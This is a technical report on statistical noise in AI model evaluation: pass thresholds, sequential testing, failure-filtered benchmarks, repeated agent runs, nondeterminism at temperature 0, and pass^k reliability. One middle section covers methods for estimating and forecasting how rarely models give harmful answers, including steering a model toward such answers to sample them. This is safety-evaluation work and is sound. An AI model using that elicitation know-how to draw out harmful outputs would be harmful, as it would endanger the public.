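Errors are symmetric around the threshold, so an item at 0.4 wrongly passes as often as an item at 0.6 wrongly fails. To reduce the error to 5%, an item at 0.6 needs about 65 attempts and an item at 0.55 needs about 270. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed.

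A single run can therefore estimate pass@1 without bias and still badly miscount the items above a threshold. On 100 items that all have a pass probability of 0.6, the expected score is 60, although the model clears a 50% threshold on all 100. On the hypothetical test A, where every pass probability is 0.3, the model passes about 30 items in a run, although it clears the threshold on none. The two counts are sure to agree only on a test like B, where every pass probability is 0 or 1.

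### Stopping early

Testers can save attempts by stopping once the answer is clear, but they have to choose the stopping rule before they start. Suppose a tester wants to show that a model is above 50% and stops at any of the three results in the table: five passes out of five, seven out of eight, or nine out of eleven. Each result on its own keeps the risk of error below 5%, but a model at exactly 50% reaches at least one 6.3% of the time. Further checks of the same kind keep raising that figure, and with unlimited attempts the model is certain to look significantly better than 50% at some point.

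Restarting the count after each failure is worse. A model with a 50% chance of passing each attempt takes 62 attempts on average to pass five in a row. If a report mentioned only those last five, they would look like valid evidence that the model's pass probability is above 50%.

Stopping early is harmless when the remaining attempts can't change the verdict. In the plan that requires 29 passes out of 29, the first failure ends the test. A model with a pass probability of 0.7 would reach its first failure in about three attempts on average, so the plan needs few attempts to reject models well below the threshold.

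The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the tester check the results after every attempt and still control the risk of error. The tester picks one pass probability below the threshold and one above it, say 0.4 and 0.6, and tracks the ratio of how likely the results are under the higher probability to how likely they are under the lower. Every pass multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.6. For a 5% risk of error on each side, the tester stops when the ratio reaches 19 or falls to 1/19.

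In this symmetrical case the rule is easy to apply by hand: the tester stops when passes lead failures by eight, or the reverse. For an item with a true pass rate of 0.6, the verdict is wrong 3.8% of the time and takes 37 attempts on average. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need about twice as many for the same accuracy. An item with a true pass rate of 0.9 takes about ten attempts.

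The saving disappears for items close to the threshold. An item with a pass rate of exactly 0.5 takes 64 attempts on average, sometimes far more, and is equally likely to be judged a pass or a fail. The tester should set a maximum number of attempts and report items that reach it as undecided.

### Items kept because a model failed them once

Some benchmark builders give each candidate question to an existing model and keep it only if the model fails. If the model gets one attempt, a question it passes with probability p is kept with probability 1 − p. A second run on the kept questions can therefore score above zero even though the model hasn't changed, as with the retest of GPT-3's past failures.

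The expected score on the second run is W/(1 − m), where W is the within-item variance (the average of p(1 − p) over items with pass probability p) and m is the mean pass probability. In the worked example from the discussion of standard errors, half of 100 items have a pass probability of 0.9 and half have 0.3. A filter that keeps the items failed on one attempt keeps about 5 of the first group and 35 of the second, and the expected score on a rerun of these 40 items is 37.5%.

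Requiring more failed attempts makes the filter stricter. If the candidate questions' pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model passes a quarter of the questions kept by a one-attempt filter more than half the time. Its expected score when rerun on the kept questions is 33% after one required failure and still 8% after ten in a row.

Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of 2,500 public expert-level questions, mostly from academics, used a filter of this kind. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. A question with a short exact answer passed the filter only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice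 question passed if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. From more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

When the four main filter models took the finished test, they scored above zero:

| Model | Score on the finished test |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% |
| o1 | 8.0% |

The Center for AI Safety and its co-authors attribute this to inherent noise in how models produce answers, since a model can answer a question correctly in one attempt and incorrectly in another. They kept such questions instead of filtering more strictly. They also warn that the models' true floor on the test is still unknown, and that small score changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

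A filter with few attempts would leave this kind of noise, but other parts of the procedure may also have contributed, and the published scores don't separate the causes. The multiple-choice rule let through questions that one of the models had answered correctly. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so blind guessing on those alone could add as much as 4.8 points. Reviewers also refined questions after the check, so some final wordings may differ from the ones the models had failed.

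The warning about small changes in score is about more than sampling error. The margins reported with the scores, such as 0.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.1 for o1, match 95% intervals for one run of 2,500 questions. They don't measure how far the filter lowered a model's score.

That matters most when a model used in the filter is compared with one that wasn't. Suppose model X has a pass probability of 0.9 on half the questions in a pool and 0.3 on the rest, while model Y has the reverse. Both average 60%. If the filter keeps only the questions X failed on a single attempt, X scores 37.5% on them and Y scores 82.5%. This is an extreme case, because real models tend to fail the same questions, but the bias always favours the model with different weaknesses. Among models released after the benchmark, GPT-5 scored 25.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6%. The filter could explain only part of their lead over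 o1 unless its effect was very large, but it could more easily explain a lead of a point or two.

Builders who want to limit the problem can require several failures per question, but by the rule of three, it takes 299 straight failures to put a question's pass probability below 1%. It takes fewer attempts to run the filter models again on the finished test, as Humanity's Last Exam did, and use those scores as the baseline instead of assuming zero. The rerun gives an unbiased estimate of each filter model's pass@1 on the surviving questions, but it doesn't remove X's disadvantage against Y.

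### Very rare outcomes

For some outcomes, even a pass probability of one in a million matters, because a model that answers a billion requests would produce such an outcome about a thousand times. These outcomes are usually harmful, such as instructions for making a poison, so a "pass" here means the model does what the tester hopes it won't.

Direct sampling is impractical for probabilities this small. With n samples and a true probability q, the expected number of hits is nq and the relative standard error is about 1/√(nq). For a probability of one in a million, it takes about three million samples to have a 95% chance of at least one hit, and about 100 million to bring the relative standard error down to 10%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses reference probabilities based on 2^32 samples, or about 4.3 billion. At a true probability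 of one in a billion, that many samples would produce about four hits on average, with a relative standard error of about 48%.

Importance sampling makes a rare outcome more common and then corrects for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer a model towards harmful answers to a fixed question and sample from the altered model. They weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one, so an answer that steering made 100 times more likely counts as one hundredth of an answer. According to Parulekar and Liu, this takes far fewer samples than direct sampling. The altered model must produce the whole range of harmful answers, because those it almost never gives will be missing from the estimate.

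Forecasting can also help when there are too few samples. A query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if every sampled answer was safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. In many of their experiments, they could use the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to write one specific harmful sentence. They use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest queries will be in a much larger deployment.

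The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and transforms each into a score, −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory limits the shapes that the upper tail of a distribution can take. For one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten scores and extends it. On this line, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

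Suppose −ln p is 16 for the riskiest query in 100 and 12 for the riskiest in 1,000. If each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies −ln p by 0.75, the forecast is 9 for 10,000 queries and 6.75 for 100,000. The riskiest query's elicitation probability p then rises from about one in nine million with 100 queries to about one in 850 with 100,000, although the model hasn't changed.

Jones and colleagues tested this on four Anthropic models from 2024, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

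The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

The aggregate risk across many queries matters as well as the risk from one bad query. If a million users each send a query with an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, although no single query is dangerous. The average error in forecasting aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. The researchers also forecast how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a fixed level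 that almost no test query had reached. The error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method.

Harmful instructions can take many forms, so a specific sentence is only a stand-in for what a developer cares about. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and searched the answers for telltale keywords. The average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 orders of magnitude. That is much lower than 1.7, but the two figures cover very different ranges of probability, because 100 or even 500 samples per query can't measure the tiny probabilities that made the other forecasts hard.

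The forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. An attacker who studies the model and adapts would break that assumption. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so an unusual sample of test queries can also change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test, because checking them at a billion queries would have meant running that many.

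Parulekar and Liu estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by splitting the rare event into a series of more common ones, a technique from physics called multilevel splitting. Their program starts with 2,000 points that represent the model's internal activity just before it picks a token. It keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that round's cutoff, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round. About 23 rounds at 40% are enough to reach one in a billion.

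Their errors are still large. They were less biased than the best older method, which tends to overestimate the rarest events, but their errors varied more from one target token to another. Across the models and types of input, the standard deviation of the error ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for the older method. At the upper end, an error of more than a thousandfold in either direction would not be unusual. Which method is better depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse.

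Repeating the estimate would not have exposed these errors, because the results agreed closely when Parulekar and Liu ran the program five times on the same targets. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error. The most likely cause is the program's assumption about how the model's internal activity is distributed. On the hardest type of input, one of 12 estimates was at least a thousandfold too low under the default assumption, compared with 11 of 12 under a normal distribution, which has thinner tails.

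The experiments used models with one to four layers, inputs of independent random tokens, and a single output token as the event. This setup is very different from a current chatbot writing a long answer to a real request, and Parulekar and Liu present the safety applications as a motivation, not an established use. For now, a developer can use such estimates to decide where to look for rare failures, but not to certify that a model's failure rate is below one in a billion.

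## Experiments that repeat the same test unchanged

Repeating a test with the same questions, prompt and settings is the most direct way to find out how much chance affects the score. Any change in the score then comes from variation in the model's answers or in the scoring.

### Ten runs each on SWE-bench Verified

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks each require a fix to a real software project. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. The configurations were the combinations of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperatures. The runs produced 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an agent's work on a task.

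The two temperatures were 0 and the one the model's developers recommend. The table gives the mean score over ten runs, in percent, and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent scaffold | R2E-Gym scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
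| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This is roughly in line with the standard deviations, since the highest and lowest of ten normally distributed results are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about 35% of the time and by more than 3 points about 16% of the time. A developer who ran an old and a new version once each could easily mistake such a difference for progress.

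The standard deviations also roughly indicate how the tasks divide between those the agent solves sometimes and those it solves always or never. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a within-item variance of about 0.11, which is about half of the total variance of 0.23. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0.2, the within-item share is about a quarter, so its results are closer to the hypothetical test B, where every item always passes or always fails.

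At temperature 0, the standard deviation rose in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold and stayed the same in the other two. It exceeded 1.5 points in three of the six. This is weak evidence that temperature 0 adds noise, because with ten runs the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. But it's clear that temperature 0 doesn't remove the noise. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2, which normally runs at 0.2, scored about the same.

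With ten results per task, Bjarnason and colleagues could also estimate pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, and pass^5, the chance that all five do. Both estimates use all 252 ways of choosing five runs from the ten. If an agent solved a task in seven runs, every choice includes at least one success, but only 21 choices, or 8%, include five.

DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had had the same pass probability, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. If every task had been certain to pass or certain to fail, both would have been 34.4%. Devstral-2 on nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, a gap of 27.1 points compared with 37.4 for DeepSWE-preview. Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst case, but that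 figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5.

Repeating a test doesn't show whether the prompt and tools gave the model a fair chance. Devstral-2 scored about 35% with the R2E-Gym scaffold and 64% with the other, and both scores were stable. Someone who used only R2E-Gym could have repeated the test a hundred times and become very sure of the 35% without learning that the model could solve nearly twice as many tasks. Repetition also doesn't reveal a badly worded question or a wrong answer key, because these affect every run alike.

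### Where the runs diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token to see how identical set-ups produce different results. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median pair first differed at token 5 when the temperature was 1.0 and at token 56 when it was 0. For Qwen3-32B, the first difference came at token 9 with a temperature of 0.6 and at token 32 with a temperature of 0. All four points fall within about the first 1% of the trajectory.

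In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature 0 produced identical text for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and introduced a syntax error. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

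The example shows that a trivial difference in wording can precede a different result, but it doesn't prove that the wording caused it. The two runs could have differed again at any later token. Early divergence is also normal in pairs of runs that end the same way, so it can't alone explain which tasks pass in one run and fail in another. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because small differences have more time to build up. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the length of the tasks.

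### Why temperature 0 does not give identical answers

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the computed probabilities still change slightly from one request to the next.

The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which the computer rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in many random orders and got 102 different totals.

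He argues that the programs that compute a language model's answers almost never add results in the order they arrive. He therefore rejects, for language models, a common explanation for the changing order, which is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once and whichever finishes first adds its result first. When he repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

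He blames the size of the batch instead. A server handles several users' requests together to save time. When the batch is large, each core can do all the additions for its own part of the work. When the batch is small, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the program splits a long sum among several of them and combines the partial sums. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The same batch would always give the same output, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests.

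*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which rounding changed which of two tokens was more likely. In one set-up, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word and continued from there.

Horace He sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 0 from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are correct, so answers with different wording can still get the same mark. On a hard problem with a long chain of reasoning, however, a change of wording can lead to a different final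 answer.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant programs so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS accepts the same diagnosis in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and describes a solution that builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work for SGLang, a program for running language models.

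Yuan and colleagues measured how much these rounding differences change scores. They ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. With BF16, a common number format that keeps only two to three significant digits, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. Scores would vary about as much if the model had an independent 50% chance of solving each problem, although 12 results allow only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

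The two models that reason at length before answering varied most on AIME 2024. The other two had standard deviations below 2 points. With FP32, a number format with about seven decimal digits of precision, the variation almost disappeared for all four models.

FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It was about as stable as FP32 and used 34% less memory. They didn't test models above 70 billion parameters, which may behave differently. Both FP32 and LayerCast require control over the computer that runs the model, which people who test a commercial model through its provider's interface don't have.

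A score that repeats exactly can still be a poor estimate of how often the model succeeds. Across six set-ups with one type of GPU, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the AIME problems in BF16 and exactly 13 (43.3%) every time in FP32. But when Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem at temperature 0.7, the model averaged about 54%, with a standard deviation between set-ups of less than 0.8 percentage points in every number format. They recommend sampling many answers when computing power allows, and using FP32 for a single run at temperature 0.

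### Short mathematics tests and a long one

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small open models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another competition, with 40 problems) and MATH500. They repeated each test with 20 random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random draws. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points from seed to seed, and varied most on the two short tests, AIME and AMC.

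Hochlehnert and colleagues call these figures standard deviations, but the higher ones can't be. If attempts are independent, the standard deviation on a 30-problem test is at most 9.1 points, so a figure of 15 must measure a wider spread, such as the gap between the best and worst runs. Variation between runs is still a practical problem, because each problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten runs. On a 30-problem test where every pass probability is 0.5, the average of ten runs still has a standard error of 2.9 points.

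They used these results to question a series of papers claiming that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, had improved small mathematics models. The claimed gains over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point for many of these models, all fell within the spread of that model's own results. This alone doesn't refute the gains, because several of the original papers had averaged between 16 and 64 runs, and an average over 16 runs varies only a quarter as much as a single run.

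The stronger evidence came from retesting the models with the same software and hardware. Their scores were well below the published ones, and applying reinforcement learning to the DeepSeek models brought little or no statistically significant gain. Gains from training on worked solutions were more reliable. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model on five computer clusters, its AIME score varied by up to 8 points, so two laboratories can disagree even if both average many runs.

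Scores on a longer test vary much less between runs. In *mmJEE-Eval*, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) collected 1,460 physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from the entrance examination for India's institutes of technology. They ran the open model Gemma3 27B on them 32 times. The scores ranged from 28.4% to 31.7%, with a mean of 29.6% and a standard deviation of 0.77 points. They used ten runs for their other models, which gives a 95% interval about 1.1 points wide for benchmark accuracy. The interval for generalized accuracy would be at least 3.7 points wide, and probably wider because the test has each question in both English and Hindi.

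Mukherjee and Ghosh excluded a much smaller model, Granite Vision 3.2 2B, because its score varied between 5.88% and 29.41% over 20 trials, which they took as a sign that the model was too weak for the test. A more likely explanation is that the trials used very few questions, since 5.88% is 1 out of 17 and 29.41% is 5 out of 17. Variation this large is ordinary with 17 questions, whereas with all 1,460 the standard deviation between runs could hardly exceed 1.3 points for any model.

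### Repeated runs of models from 2026

More recent and capable models vary by similar amounts. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, reports three complete runs each for GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points. The ranking of the models never changed. A language model judges the results, and when it judged the same finished work three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Much of the variation between runs may therefore come from the judge.

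*Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, found more variation. Across three runs each, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. Differences between repeated speed measurements of the same finished programs accounted for about a third of the variance, but that share is extremely uncertain. The paper concludes that a difference of a few points between single runs isn't enough to rank agents. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

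Individual results can change a good deal between runs even when the average stays steady. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of the coding model GLM-5.1 had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a quality index from 0 to 100. Yet of 32 test situations, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The testers chose a mid-range model because they expected it to vary, so a stronger or weaker one might have fewer mixed results.

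*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of building websites, contains an accidental repeat at temperature 0. One version of the test adds a simulated user who comments only after a first attempt has failed, so the first attempts in both versions are the same test. Between the two versions, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail for the model M2.7, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) did for GLM-5. If tasks switched independently, the pass rate of a whole run would have a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points. But the tasks belong to projects of about 20 each, and one project's score fell from 60% to 25%. A swing that large suggests tasks in the same project tend to fail together, which would make the whole score vary more.

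Tasks that leave an agent free to choose its own strategy can give very different results from run to run. *Business Arena* (2026) has agents trade in a simulated marketplace and scores them by their final wealth. With ten runs per model, differences between runs of the same model made up 35% of the variation in scores. An average of five runs had a reliability of 0.89, meaning 89% of the variance in such averages reflected differences between models. For a single run, the figure would be about 0.63. All runs used the same simulated market, so the models might rank differently in another one.

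*Automating ML for Science* (2026) hints at which successes repeat. Claude Opus 4.6 worked on six scientific machine-learning problems four times each. Gains from routine engineering, such as switching to a stronger base model, appeared in nearly every run, while gains that depended on a new idea about the problem varied more between runs.

### Runs needed to compare two systems

Suppose two systems have the same standard deviation σ between runs, and their true average scores differ by Δ points. To find the number of runs each system needs, Bjarnason and colleagues use the formula

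n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

With the same error rates as in Miller's formula, z₁ and z₂ are 1.96 and 0.84, so n is about 15.7 × σ²/Δ². If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each system (15.7 × 2.25/4 = 8.8, rounded up). The three columns below use the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiment.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
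|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 0.5 points | 31 | 142 | 204 |

The number of runs needed rises with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but it is much slower than that for very small differences. Detecting a small difference still takes many attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs of each of two systems would take 36,000 attempts, more than half as many as their whole experiment.

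The formula assumes the tester already knows the standard deviation. If the tester has to estimate it from the same runs, each system needs about one more run. With one run per system and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two scores must differ by 4.2 points for the difference to be significant, and the true difference must be about 5.9 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated one coding task many times with different agents and models. It found that a few attempts were enough to pick out a good piece of work, as long as the tester first checked that the agent had followed the rules, but that ranking the combinations of agent and model took tens of runs.

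These run counts apply only to benchmark accuracy. If the difference between two systems' pass probabilities varied across tasks as much as in Miller's example, even unlimited runs on 500 tasks would not reliably detect a difference in generalized accuracy smaller than about 4.2 points.

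## Tests that require every attempt to succeed

A model that passes a task 90% of the time will pass it ten times in a row only about 35% of the time. The second figure matters more to anyone who leaves the model to work unsupervised on such tasks. The metric pass^k measures it directly, as the chance that all k attempts at an item succeed.

### Estimating pass^k from a few attempts

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits the measure to Yao and colleagues, who published the benchmark τ-bench in 2024. τ-bench simulates customer service, where handling one conversation well doesn't make up for issuing a wrong refund in the next. The agent talks with a customer, looks up records in a database and takes actions such as issuing refunds or cancelling bookings.

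If a model passes an item c times in n attempts, the estimate of pass^k for that item is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only passes. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated pass^5 on SWE-bench Verified this way. The estimate is zero when c is smaller than k. Averaging the estimates over all items gives pass^k for the test.

With six attempts per item and k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four of them. The table compares the formula with the shortcut of raising the observed pass rate to the fourth power.

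| Passes in six attempts | Estimate of pass^4 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 33% | 48% |
| 4 | 7% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 6% |

The shortcut overestimates the chance that every attempt passes. If the pass probability is 0.5, the true chance of four passes in a row is 6.25%, but the shortcut averages 13% over many sets of six attempts, because a lucky set raises the fourth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it. The formula averages exactly 6.25%, because any four of the six attempts are as good a sample as any other four. Its estimate for a single item is very coarse, since six attempts allow only the values in the table, so it is useful mainly as an average over many items.

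### A hundred attempts at each question

In the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much a score depends on the standard for passing. They gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the 198 four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question 100 times under each of four prompts, at temperature 0. Under the three standards, a question counted as passed if the model got it right at least 51 times, at least 90 times or all 100 times.

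The table shows how far the share of questions passed exceeded 25%, the expected score from random guessing, when the testers used the benchmark's standard prompt.

| Correct answers required | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 | 21.7 points | 14.1 points |
| 90 of 100 | 11.1 points | 7.6 points |
| 100 of 100 | 5.1 points | 4.5 points |

GPT-4o beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin at the standards of 51 and 90 correct answers, and GPT-4o mini did so only at 51. Meincke and colleagues conclude that neither model significantly beat random guessing at the strictest standard.

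The 25% baseline makes this conclusion unnecessarily pessimistic. Someone who made a new random guess each time would get 51 of 100 right on fewer than one question in ten million, and would practically never get all 100 right. A baseline of 25% fits only a guesser who picks one option at random and then repeats it 100 times. A model at temperature 0 may behave somewhat like that, so the comparison has some meaning, but the results don't show that the models were guessing.

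The wording of the prompt also mattered more when every answer had to be correct. The standard prompt told the model to reply with "The correct answer is" followed by its choice. Without this instruction, GPT-4o lost 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini lost 12.1 points when all 100 answers to a question had to be correct, but neither changed significantly when only 51 had to be. Some of the loss could have come from the scorer occasionally failing to recognise a correct answer in free text.

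Meincke and colleagues also compared a polite opening ("Please answer the following question") with a commanding one ("I order you to answer the following question"). On individual questions, GPT-4o's pass rate differed by as much as 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. Over all 198 questions, these differences cancelled out.

### Newer agents

Later models are far more capable, but Rabanser and colleagues found that they still often fail tasks they have solved before. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and gave each model five attempts at every task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants that browse the web and work with files, and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench.

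They measured outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. With five runs, the expected value is 1 − 3.2W, where W is the within-item variance from the discussion of standard errors. If every task had a pass probability of 0.9, outcome consistency would average about 0.71.

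Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it, so random sampling can't explain the variation in those cases. They also found that an agent tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. The way consistency is measured may also contribute, because a model that fails all five attempts at a task is scored as perfectly consistent. When a weak model improves enough to solve some of those tasks occasionally, its consistency score falls. pass^k doesn't have this problem because it scores consistent failure as zero.

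The paper's main finding is that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in overall reliability. Improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The overall score measures much more than repeated success, because it averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the accuracy of the agent's own confidence. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. The separate results for repeated runs are more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether an agent will finish the same task every time.

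The same research group drew on an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter about draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. The guidance treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The letter argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement and recommends that "single-run results should not be presented as establishing reliable capability".

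The letter's main argument is that two agents with the same accuracy can need very different treatment. If an agent always fails the same tasks, as in hypothetical test B, its developer can repair those weaknesses or keep the agent away from such work. Neither remedy is available when the agent fails different tasks each time, as in test A. The letter adds that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to act alone.

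### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Google DeepMind released a benchmark on 24 November 2026 that applies the every-time standard to easy questions. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe 544 elementary prompts, some with images. One shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* gives the aim as measuring whether models can solve such tasks "every single time".

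*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 136 families of four prompts. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The models answered each prompt six times, with no system prompt, web search or code. The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts, or 16 in all.

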